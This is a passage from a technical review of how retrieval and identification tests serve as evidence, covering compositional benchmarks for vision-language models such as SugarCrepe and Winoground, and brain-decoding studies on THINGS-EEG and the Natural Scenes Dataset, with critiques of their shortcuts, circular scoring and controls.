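Ordinary fine-tuning raised retrieval scores but lowered accuracy on word order. NegCLIP was far more accurate on word order than the ordinarily fine-tuned model, though slightly worse at retrieval. A model's retrieval score on a random gallery can therefore rise while its accuracy on word order falls.

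The text encoder can also lower the loss by placing odd-sounding sentences far from all images, without comparing them with the picture, because a false caption appears only in the denominator and is never right for any image. NegCLIP's scores on single relations are consistent with this shortcut. On "wearing", where one caption has a shirt wearing a man, accuracy rose from 47% to 99%. On "to the left of" and "to the right of", where both captions are equally plausible, it rose only from 49% to 50%. Accuracy rose from 54% to 75% on "in front of" but fell from 56% to 29% on "behind", as would happen if the model had learned to prefer captions that name certain objects first.

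Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with each type of hard negative, then tested it on distractors made by the older rules and on SugarCrepe's to measure how much of the gain survived. The older rules produce negated captions, which SugarCrepe omits because the word "not" gives the answer away. The last row therefore uses SugarCrepe's added objects and attributes instead.

| Type of hard negative in training | Older rules: without | With | SugarCrepe: without | With |
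|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 77.1% | 94.5% | 84.8% | 88.3% |
| Swap | 68.8% | 94.5% | 70.8% | 76.2% |
| Negation | 61.2% | 99.5% | 85.6% | 85.8% |

About a fifth of the gain remained for replacements and swaps, and almost none remained for negation. A model trained on swaps seemed close to human accuracy on the older test but was 23 points below it on SugarCrepe.

Some researchers doubt that training on hard negatives is the right approach. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) notes that generating false captions with a language model is resource-intensive, and generating false images even more so. It proposes a way to train for compositional understanding without either.

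### SugarCrepe without the image

SugarCrepe was balanced against two text models, but other models can still score well on it without the images. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) examined 17 benchmarks of this kind in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*. For one baseline, they trained a captioning model, gave it only the two captions at test time, and took the more probable one as its answer. After fine-tuning on MS-COCO captions, it averaged 82.4% on SugarCrepe, while CLIP, which was given the images, averaged 72.9%.

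The result varied with the type of distractor. The blind model scored over 97% on distractors that added something to the caption, because an unusual extra detail makes a sentence less probable. It also beat CLIP on swapped attributes (78.4% against 64.0%) and swapped objects (74.4% against 61.4%), the types that most directly test word order. CLIP did better on replaced objects (90.9% against 71.6%).

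Fine-tuning on MS-COCO helped the blind model because SugarCrepe's true captions come from MS-COCO and its false ones from ChatGPT, so a model trained on MS-COCO captions can use their style to pick the true caption. This may also explain part of the gain in Hsieh and colleagues' experiment, where ordinary fine-tuning on MS-COCO raised CLIP's score on SugarCrepe's swaps from 63.3% to 70.8%, a larger gain than the one from adding hard negatives.

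Filtering failed because it removed only the clues that one model used. The grammar model Hsieh and colleagues used for filtering averages 52.7% on SugarCrepe. Two related models, trained on other language tasks, average 67.8% and 68.5%, and the language model Flan-T5-XL averages 79.5%. Udandarao and colleagues conclude that another model will always find a difference, and recommend taking true and false captions from the same source. Images have the same problem when the true ones are photographs and the false ones are generated.

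### Relations and attributes in 2026

*How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) examines why CLIP-style encoders fail on these distinctions. It reports that the embedding of a scene with several objects can be broken down into a part for each object, so the embedding contains information about which attribute belongs to which object. But CLIP combines attributes and objects by a rule so complicated that a neural network trained to imitate it failed on new combinations. The paper suggests this may be why the image and text encoders disagree on such combinations.

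*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) traces other failures to what people leave out of captions. Annotators avoid "left" and "right", which depend on point of view, and write "a group of" instead of large numbers. Both contrastive and generative models did worst on these distinctions. The paper also found that CLIP ignores negation completely. Its accuracy on negated attributes is about 100% minus its accuracy on the plain ones, because it gets the negated version right only where it gets the plain version wrong. This score is more informative than one near 50%, because it shows what the model is doing.

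Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, studied where such information arises inside a network. They turned captions into images of printed text, so that one image encoder could process both captions and scenes, and computed Recall@1 from the embeddings at every layer. The scenes were artificial arrangements of 20 kinds of fruit, with captions such as "3 apples", "tiny orange" and "apple right of banana". In a CLIP-type encoder with about a billion parameters, retrieval rose above chance only in the deepest layers. Scores were highest for number, then size, and much lower for direction, but all were low. Two encoders of the same size trained only on images stayed near chance throughout.

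Karki and colleagues take the late rise as a sign of meaningful relational structure, but scoring above chance is not enough to show this. The test of number has 80 labels, four for each fruit, so chance is 1.25%. A decoder that recognised the fruit but could not count would score 25%, and the same holds for size. The test of direction has 1,520 labels, so chance is 0.07%, but an encoder that recognised both fruits and ignored their positions would score 12.5%. Only scores above 25% on number and size, and above 12.5% on direction, would be clear evidence of the relations themselves. Some of the weakness on direction may come from the test, which has a larger gallery and gives the same scene separate labels, such as "apple right of banana" and "banana left of apple". If the scoring accepts only one of them, a perfect encoder would be right half the time.

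Another of their experiments is easier to interpret. They paired 90 object names with unrelated words that differ by one letter, such as "horse" and "house", and measured which printed word was closer to a photograph of the object. All the encoders gave both words similar scores in the early layers, but the correct word scored higher in the deepest layers of the CLIP-type encoder. Both candidates are ordinary words, so an encoder could not find the correct one by rejecting an odd sentence, and matching the approximate look of the word would not be enough.

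### When each modality alone gives chance

Instead of filtering its examples, a test can use a design that gives no advantage to models that ignore the image. Each Winoground example has two photographs and two captions, and each caption is right for only one photograph. A model that sees only the text prefers the same caption for both photographs, so it is right exactly half the time. Its text score is zero, because that score requires both choices to be right. A model that sees only the images likewise has an image score of zero. Udandarao and colleagues recommend this kind of two-way matching. If a test lacks this structure, testers should report the best text-only and image-only scores they can find, and count only a model's improvement over them. By that standard, CLIP's 62% on ARO's attribution test is no evidence that it connects attributes with objects in the picture, because Vera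 scores 83% without the picture.

If a model given only the image or only the text scores at chance, then a two-way accuracy of A is equivalent to identifying the answer in a share 2A − 1 of the cases and guessing in the rest. An accuracy of 75% would correspond to identifying the answer in half of the cases. This estimate applies only to the distinction the tester varied. BLIP scored 88% on ARO's attributes and 59% on its relations, so success on one does not ensure success on the other. Neither score shows that the model could find the right photograph among thousands.

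Hard negatives also test only half of the definition of semantic content, that an embedding changes when the meaning does. A text encoder that responded to every small change in wording might correctly reject "dog on grass" for the beach photograph but also reject the accurate paraphrase "a dog by the sea". Udandarao and colleagues recommend including several correct captions along with several wrong ones, which would expose this problem because the model would have to score each paraphrase above every false caption.

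## What retrieval from brain recordings shows

Brain decoding is the attempt to work out, from a recording of brain activity, what a person was seeing, hearing or imagining. A decoder for pictures usually predicts features of the picture, such as its CLIP embedding. Researchers could instead train it to sort recordings into fixed classes, but recording time is expensive and nobody can collect examples of everything a person might look at. An identification test is a retrieval test with the prediction as the query, so its gallery can include any photograph that an image encoder can process, even one of something absent from the training recordings.

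### Identifying photographs from brain scans

In *Identifying natural images from human brain activity*, Kay, Naselaris and colleagues (2008) established the approach that later studies followed. They recorded responses to natural photographs with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood flow related to neural activity. For each voxel, the small block of tissue that is the scan's unit of resolution, they fitted a model that predicted its response from the position, angle and fineness of the edges in a photograph. They then recorded responses to new photographs, predicted the activity that each candidate photograph would cause, and chose the candidate whose predicted activity best matched the recording.

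With 120 candidates, chance is 0.8%. HealthDay's *Brain Scans Let Computer Read Visual Activity* reports that the choice was right between 72% and 92% of the time, and that Kay and Naselaris were themselves in the scanner. A simpler model, which described only the part of the picture that each voxel responds to, did much worse, so success depended on finer detail. Even the full model contained no objects or categories, so the experiment is good evidence that brain activity carries detailed information about a particular photograph but no evidence that the decoder matched photographs by their meaning.

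### Two hundred photographs of two hundred things

A common test today uses THINGS-EEG, a dataset in which ten people watched photographs of objects in rapid succession while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. *Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (Du, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. The training recordings cover 1,654 kinds of object, with ten photographs of each. The test recordings cover another 200 kinds, with one photograph of each, which the participants saw 80 times. Researchers average the repeated recordings to reduce noise and match the result to one of the 200 photographs, so chance accuracy is 0.5%.

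Each of the 200 test photographs shows a different concept, so no distractor shares the concept of the right answer. A decoder that recognised every concept but nothing else about the photographs would score 100%, and a decoder that recovered only outlines and colours could too. The test therefore cannot distinguish recognising a concept from recognising a particular photograph.

The design rules out some weaker explanations. A decoder cannot succeed by sorting recordings into classes it has already learned, because the test concepts are absent from the training data. Identifying only a concept's broad group would not be enough either. Du and colleagues divide the concepts into six groups, such as animals, food and vehicles, and this approach would be right for about 6 of the 200 queries, or 3%.

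Scores on this test have risen quickly. The table lists the top-one accuracies that Du and colleagues report for decoders trained and tested on the same person and for decoders tested on a person not in the training data.

| Method | Same person | New person |
|---|---|---|
| NICE | 16.1% | 6.2% |
| ATM | 27.1% | 11.9% |
| Neural-MCRL | 32.4% | 14.0% |
| UBP | 50.9% | 12.4% |
| NeuroBridge | 63.2% | 19.0% |
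| Shallow Alignment (Du and colleagues) | 82.6% | 21.8% |

All six methods train a network to match recordings to the output of a pretrained image encoder. The encoder's early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones increasingly to kinds of object. NICE, ATM and Neural-MCRL use the final layer. UBP and NeuroBridge also degrade the photographs, for example by blurring them, before encoding. Du and colleagues leave the photographs intact and use an intermediate layer, which for their best encoder, InternViT, was about 60% of the way through.

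Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of layer. With its final layer, DINOv2 reached 17.5%, compared with 40.3% for ResNet-50, a much smaller encoder. Using the best intermediate layer instead raised DINOv2's accuracy by 58 percentage points, and every encoder gained at least 22. Averaging the similarity scores from several neighbouring layers, and learning which regions of each photograph to weight most heavily, raised InternViT's accuracy to 91.3%.

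Du and colleagues chose the layer by comparing about ten layers on the test photographs, and they call this part of the work exploratory. Picking the best layer on the test data inflates its score, but probably by much less than 22 points. The gain is much smaller for new people, at 2.8 points over NeuroBridge, so most of what these decoders learn is specific to one person's recordings.

### Visual detail or meaning

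To find out what the intermediate layers added, Du and colleagues looked at the wrong answers. For each query, they counted how many of the five highest-ranked photographs, apart from the right answer, belonged to the same broad group as the photograph the person had seen. For the participant they examined, this share rose steadily with layer depth, while top-one accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer and fell sharply at the last one.

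One query was a recording of someone looking at an ostrich. The decoder that used the intermediate layer ranked the ostrich first, but its other top results included a baby's crib and a table, which also have thin legs. The decoder that used the final layer had a lower retrieval score, but its errors were closer in meaning to the ostrich, since nearly all its top results were animals, such as sheep, pigeons and dogs.

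This is strong evidence that the latest gains come mainly from visual form. The recordings, photographs and gallery were the same at every layer, so only the target embedding could have caused the change. The success of blurring fits this explanation, because a scalp recording probably carries little fine texture, and a target without that texture is easier to predict. A target that encodes only the kind of object omits the shape that the recording does carry. The recordings also carry some category information, as the sheep and pigeons show.

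A test with text can approach the question from the other side, because a sentence describes what a photograph shows but shares none of its outlines. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MindAlign*, trained an EEG encoder on THINGS-EEG together with photographs and one-sentence descriptions written by a language model. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{EEG–image}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{image–text}}$$

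where each term is a contrastive loss and α sets the weight of the text. With α = 0.1, the encoder found the right photograph among 200 for 54.1% of recordings, but the right description for only 8.4%. Raising α to 0.7 increased text retrieval to 11.8%. Image retrieval was already down to 49.9% at α = 0.5, below the 52.8% that the encoder reached with no text at all.

The gap between 54.1% and 8.4% suggests that the EEG embeddings contain much more information about how a photograph looks than about how it would be described in words. But the loss never compares a recording with a description directly, so some of the gap may come from training. The descriptions may also be hard to tell apart. The score that the photographs' own embeddings reach against the same descriptions would be a fairer comparison than 100%.

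Chen and colleagues give two reasons to think that their encoder captures meaning. Its embeddings of the 200 recordings cluster by category, most clearly for animals and food, and its mistakes are often close in meaning to the right answer, such as a ferry for a cruise ship. But a ferry also looks like a cruise ship, and animals look more like one another than like vehicles, so visual similarity could also explain both observations. They also found that sensors over the visual areas at the back of the head contributed most to accuracy.

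A direct test would replace each photograph in the gallery with a different photograph of the same thing, as Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni did with two photographs of beavers. Accuracy would drop if the decoder identified particular pictures rather than concepts, and otherwise would stay about the same.

### Simple decoders and photographs seen in the scanner

Much fMRI work uses the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which contains scans of eight people who each viewed thousands of MS-COCO photographs. *Retrieval-Based Brain Decoding by Alignment, not Complexity* compares decoders on NSD, on scans of people listening to stories, and on scans of people listening to music. The traditional decoder is ridge regression, a linear regression that minimises the distance between the predicted and true embeddings while penalising large weights. The alternatives use the contrastive loss, with either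 linear layers only or both linear and non-linear layers. The table gives top-one accuracy.

| Decoder | Photographs (about 980) | Sentences (250) | Music clips (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 15.8% | 29.1% | 22.7% |
| Contrastive, linear, each person separately | 18.8% | 37.2% | 27.4% |
| Contrastive, linear, shared across people | 24.3% | 42.0% | 33.1% |
| Contrastive, non-linear, shared across people | 20.9% | 38.2% | 25.4% |

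The linear contrastive decoder beat the more complex one on all three kinds of stimulus. The paper attributes this to the way each fMRI measurement averages over many neurons and several seconds, which makes the recorded relation nearly linear even though individual neurons respond non-linearly. The paper draws this conclusion only for averaged data of this kind and does not rule out that non-linear decoders could do better on larger datasets or less processed recordings.

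The paper attributes the lead over ridge regression to the contrastive objective, but the second row suggests this is only part of the reason. On photographs, 5.5 of the 8.5 points disappear when the contrastive decoder cannot pool data across people. The remaining 3 points are a fairer estimate of what the loss adds, assuming the ridge regressions were also fitted to one person at a time. Some of that advantage is expected, because the contrastive decoder is trained on the same task it is tested on.

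Other researchers generate a picture from the scan and test whether it resembles the photograph the person saw more than it resembles another one. Takagi and Nishimoto (2023), in *Improving visual image reconstruction from human brain activity using latent diffusion models*, predicted the internal features of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, from NSD scans. They generated five pictures per scan and averaged the two-way accuracy over them. Their basic method averaged 71.0% to 81.8%, depending on which image network's features they used to compare the pictures. Adding a caption decoded from the scan raised the range to 80.9–91.5%, and adding a rough image from another decoding method raised the highest average to 92.9%. By the formula for a category-only decoder, seven equal categories would be enough to reach 92.9%.

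Takagi and Nishimoto found that about 7% of their test photographs were in the data used to train Stable Diffusion. With those photographs removed, accuracy on one set of features was 74.3%, so the score did not come simply from the generator having memorised test photographs. They did not test for overlap between the photographs in the training scans and those in the test scans.

### Shared clusters and output dimension collapse

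Shirakawa and colleagues examined this second kind of overlap. They plotted the CLIP embeddings of the NSD captions and found about 40 clusters, most of which a single word such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis" could describe. The training and test photographs fell into the same clusters. For many test photographs, the training set also contained photographs with nearly the same layout. They concluded that the decoders of Takagi and Nishimoto and of a similar system, Brain-Diffuser, mostly classify a scan into a familiar cluster, and the image generator then adds details that were not decoded from the scan.

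They traced this behaviour to the regression. Let $x$ be a new recording, $X$ the matrix of training recordings with one per row, $y_i$ the embedding of training photograph $i$, and $\lambda$ the size of the penalty. The ridge prediction is then

$$\hat y=\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\,y_i,\qquad m=X\left(X^{\top}X+\lambda I\right)^{-1}x$$

Every prediction is a weighted sum of the training embeddings, so if those embeddings vary in only a few directions, the predictions do too. Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. For example, a decoder trained only on images of skiing and giraffes will tend to predict a mixture of the two when the person is looking at a teapot.

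Zhang and colleagues note that using a weighted sum of training embeddings strictly restricts predictions only when there are fewer training photographs than embedding dimensions. With 8,859 training photographs and 512 dimensions, weighted sums can in principle reach any point in the embedding space. In practice, the penalty restricts predictions by concentrating them on the directions in which the training embeddings vary most.

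Simulations supported the account. A linear decoder trained on few clusters never identified a cluster it had not seen, but one trained on the same amount of data from many clusters identified new clusters as accurately as old ones. The number of clusters needed grew in proportion to the number of dimensions, so a diverse enough dataset need not be impossibly large.

Shirakawa and colleagues then tested the idea on real scans. They removed one cluster at a time from the NSD training data, such as all the skiing photographs, and decoded scans of people looking at photographs from that cluster. The decoder often assigned none of these scans to the right cluster. A control decoder trained on the same number of photographs, drawn from all the clusters, did much better. Two-way accuracy often stayed above chance even when cluster identification failed completely, because a prediction can be in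 the wrong cluster and still be slightly closer to the right photograph than to a random one.

In another test, the gallery contained one test photograph and all 8,859 training photographs, and Brain-Diffuser's CLIP predictions had close to zero accuracy. This is harder than retrieval from an ordinary gallery of the same size, because predictions built from training embeddings tend to lie near training photographs. Features from the middle layers of VGG19, an image-recognition network, still achieved moderate accuracy.

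The critics also used Deeprecon, a dataset without the overlap. Its test pictures show different categories from its training pictures and include simple geometric shapes. The text-guided systems produced realistic but wrong pictures, even when the person had seen only a plain shape. An older method, iCNN, which adjusts a picture until its network features match those decoded from the brain, gave faithful results on both datasets. Deeprecon has only 1,200 training photographs, so part of the failure may reflect a shortage of data, though the cluster experiment shows that missing categories worsen the results even at equal sample sizes. Yukiyasu Kamitani, one of the critics, also helped to develop iCNN, and the Deeprecon data come from the same study as iCNN. The comparison between methods therefore deserves more caution than the cluster experiments, which do not depend on iCNN.

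Takagi and Nishimoto's original study generated five pictures for each scan and showed the one most similar to the photograph. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated this procedure after shuffling each voxel's values across the test scans, which destroys any relation between a scan and its photograph. They still obtained convincing pictures, because choosing the best of several random outputs produces some matches by chance. If a random output fell into one of 40 equal clusters, it would match the photograph's cluster 2.5% of the time, and at least one of five outputs would match roughly 12% of the time. Among 980 photographs, that gives more than 100 apparent successes to choose from. Brain-Diffuser's developers did not select pictures in this way, and Takagi and Nishimoto's later paper shows three of the five pictures, chosen at random.

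The critique applies less to retrieval than to generated pictures. A retrieval test has no generator to invent details, and a decoder that recovered only the 40 clusters would identify at most 40 of 980 photographs, or 4.1%. Ridge regression reached 15.8% and the linear contrastive decoder 24.3%, so both must recover finer distinctions than the clusters. The critique does show that success on NSD may not extend to new kinds of scene. THINGS-EEG avoids this problem by keeping its test concepts out of the training data, but it doesn't show whether the decoder matches form or meaning.

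### Scoring pictures with the features that made them

A two-way score can also be misleading when a study uses the same features to make a picture and to judge it. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*, reanalysed a 2024 study by Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima, which reconstructed pictures that people had imagined. Koide-Majima and colleagues decoded features from the scan, adjusted a picture until its features matched them, and then measured success in the same feature space.

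In the reanalysis, Shirakawa and colleagues generated pictures from the decoded CLIP features alone. The pictures looked very different from the targets, yet comparing them by CLIP features gave a two-way accuracy of about 75% among ten natural images, while comparing them by pixel correlation gave near-chance accuracy. The method adjusts each picture to make its CLIP features agree with the decoded ones, so the CLIP-based score mostly measures the decoded features and would hardly change if the picture were unrecognisable.

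The 75% is still evidence that the scans contained some information about the imagined pictures, because the decoded features came from the scans. The amount is small, since with ten pictures in two equal categories, a decoder that recovered only the category would score 78%. The near-chance pixel correlation shows that the reconstructions did not resemble the targets in layout, but they may still have had the right content, because two photographs of the same animal in different poses would also have a low correlation.

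Circularity can also distort comparisons between methods. Zhang and colleagues note that the 2024 study reported 75.6% for its own method on imagined natural images and 50.4% for iCNN, but scored each method with its own similarity measure. The choice of judge can also move a result from above chance to below it. In a separate benchmark of imagined pictures, people chose iCNN's reconstruction correctly 66% of the time, while a comparison using CLIP features was correct 42% of the time, with chance at 50%.

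The reanalysis also found that the main figures showed only one participant's results and that the other participants' results looked worse. Repeated runs on the same scan gave noticeably different pictures, and none consistently matched the quality of the published examples. Removing the study's two main innovations made little difference to the results, in a comparison that again used a version of iCNN as the benchmark.

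### Why identification is stronger evidence than realism

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, defend identification tests by comparing how often genuine and spurious decoders would pass them. A decoder is genuine here if its output carries information from the particular recording, and spurious if the output comes from a generator's habits or from a category alone. The strength of a successful test is the likelihood ratio

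$$\text{LR}=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{genuine})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{spurious})}$$

A genuine decoder might produce a realistic-looking image 95% of the time and a spurious one 90% of the time, because the image generator makes nearly everything look realistic. The genuine decoder is then 1.06 times as likely to produce such an image. But a genuine decoder might pick the true photograph out of 100 candidates 90% of the time and a spurious one 1% of the time, a ratio of 90. Someone who began with a 10% belief that the decoder was genuine would raise it to 10.5% after seeing a realistic image, and to 91% after a correct identification.

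These probabilities are illustrative, and the ratio is 90 only if the spurious decoder falls to chance. With 100 random candidates, a decoder that could identify only which of 40 equally sized categories the photograph belonged to would succeed 37% of the time, so the ratio would be about 2.4. Drawing the distractors from the photograph's own category would restore it to 90. Kamitani and Shirakawa also recommend this, and warn that a two-way test is weak because a guess succeeds half the time. The ratio for a single two-way trial can never exceed 2, and repeated trials add less evidence than they seem to if they share the same errors.

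The ratio also depends on the rival explanation. On THINGS-EEG, an accuracy of 82.6% is 165 times what guessing would achieve, which is overwhelming evidence against guessing. But a decoder that matched outlines without recognising any object might score just as well, in which case the ratio against that explanation would be about 1.

Kamitani and Shirakawa cite as evidence a 2025 reanalysis that was still under review, and they disclose that they co-wrote it. Their worked example also relies on their own earlier critique of reconstruction. Their argument from likelihood ratios does not depend on either paper, since a reader can check it with any assumed pair of probabilities.

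### Running the decoder on the wrong recording

The likelihood ratio is useful only if researchers measure how often a decoder succeeds without the relevant information. Zhang and colleagues propose doing this by rerunning the finished decoder on a recording from another trial and scoring the output against the original photograph. They call the drop in score the neural dependence:

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\left[\text{score with own recording}\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\text{score with another recording}\right]$$

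Dividing Δ by the original score minus chance gives the share of above-chance performance that depends on the recording. The other recording can come from a trial with any other stimulus, or only from trials with a different stimulus in the same category.

Swapping brain recordings both between and within categories helps show what a decoder extracts from them. Suppose a decoder extracts only the photograph's category, recognises 40 equally sized categories, and scores 98.8% on a two-way test with random distractors. Replacing each recording with one of a photograph from another category would lower its score to about 49%, showing that it uses the brain data. Replacing each recording with another from the same category would leave its score at 98.8%, showing that it gets nothing from the data beyond the category.

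In tests of MIRAGE, a system for reconstructing imagined pictures, people chose between a reconstruction and a second picture that the system had generated from an unrelated brain pattern. Both pictures looked equally polished, so people could not pick the right one by its realism.

A control that uses mismatched recordings has to include every step that could produce a false success. Kamitani and Shirakawa point out that checking the generator alone does not account for the effect of selecting pictures. If researchers show the best of five pictures for the original recording, they must also choose the best of five for the mismatched one. Otherwise, the control will make the original result look better than it is.

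Zhang and colleagues describe neural dependence as a proposal not yet validated on independent data. They also say that a positive within-category result is necessary but not sufficient, since a decoder could use one detail of the recording while the generator produced all the others without using the recording. On the THINGS-EEG test set, the within-category version could use only broad groups such as animals, because each of the 200 photographs shows a different concept.
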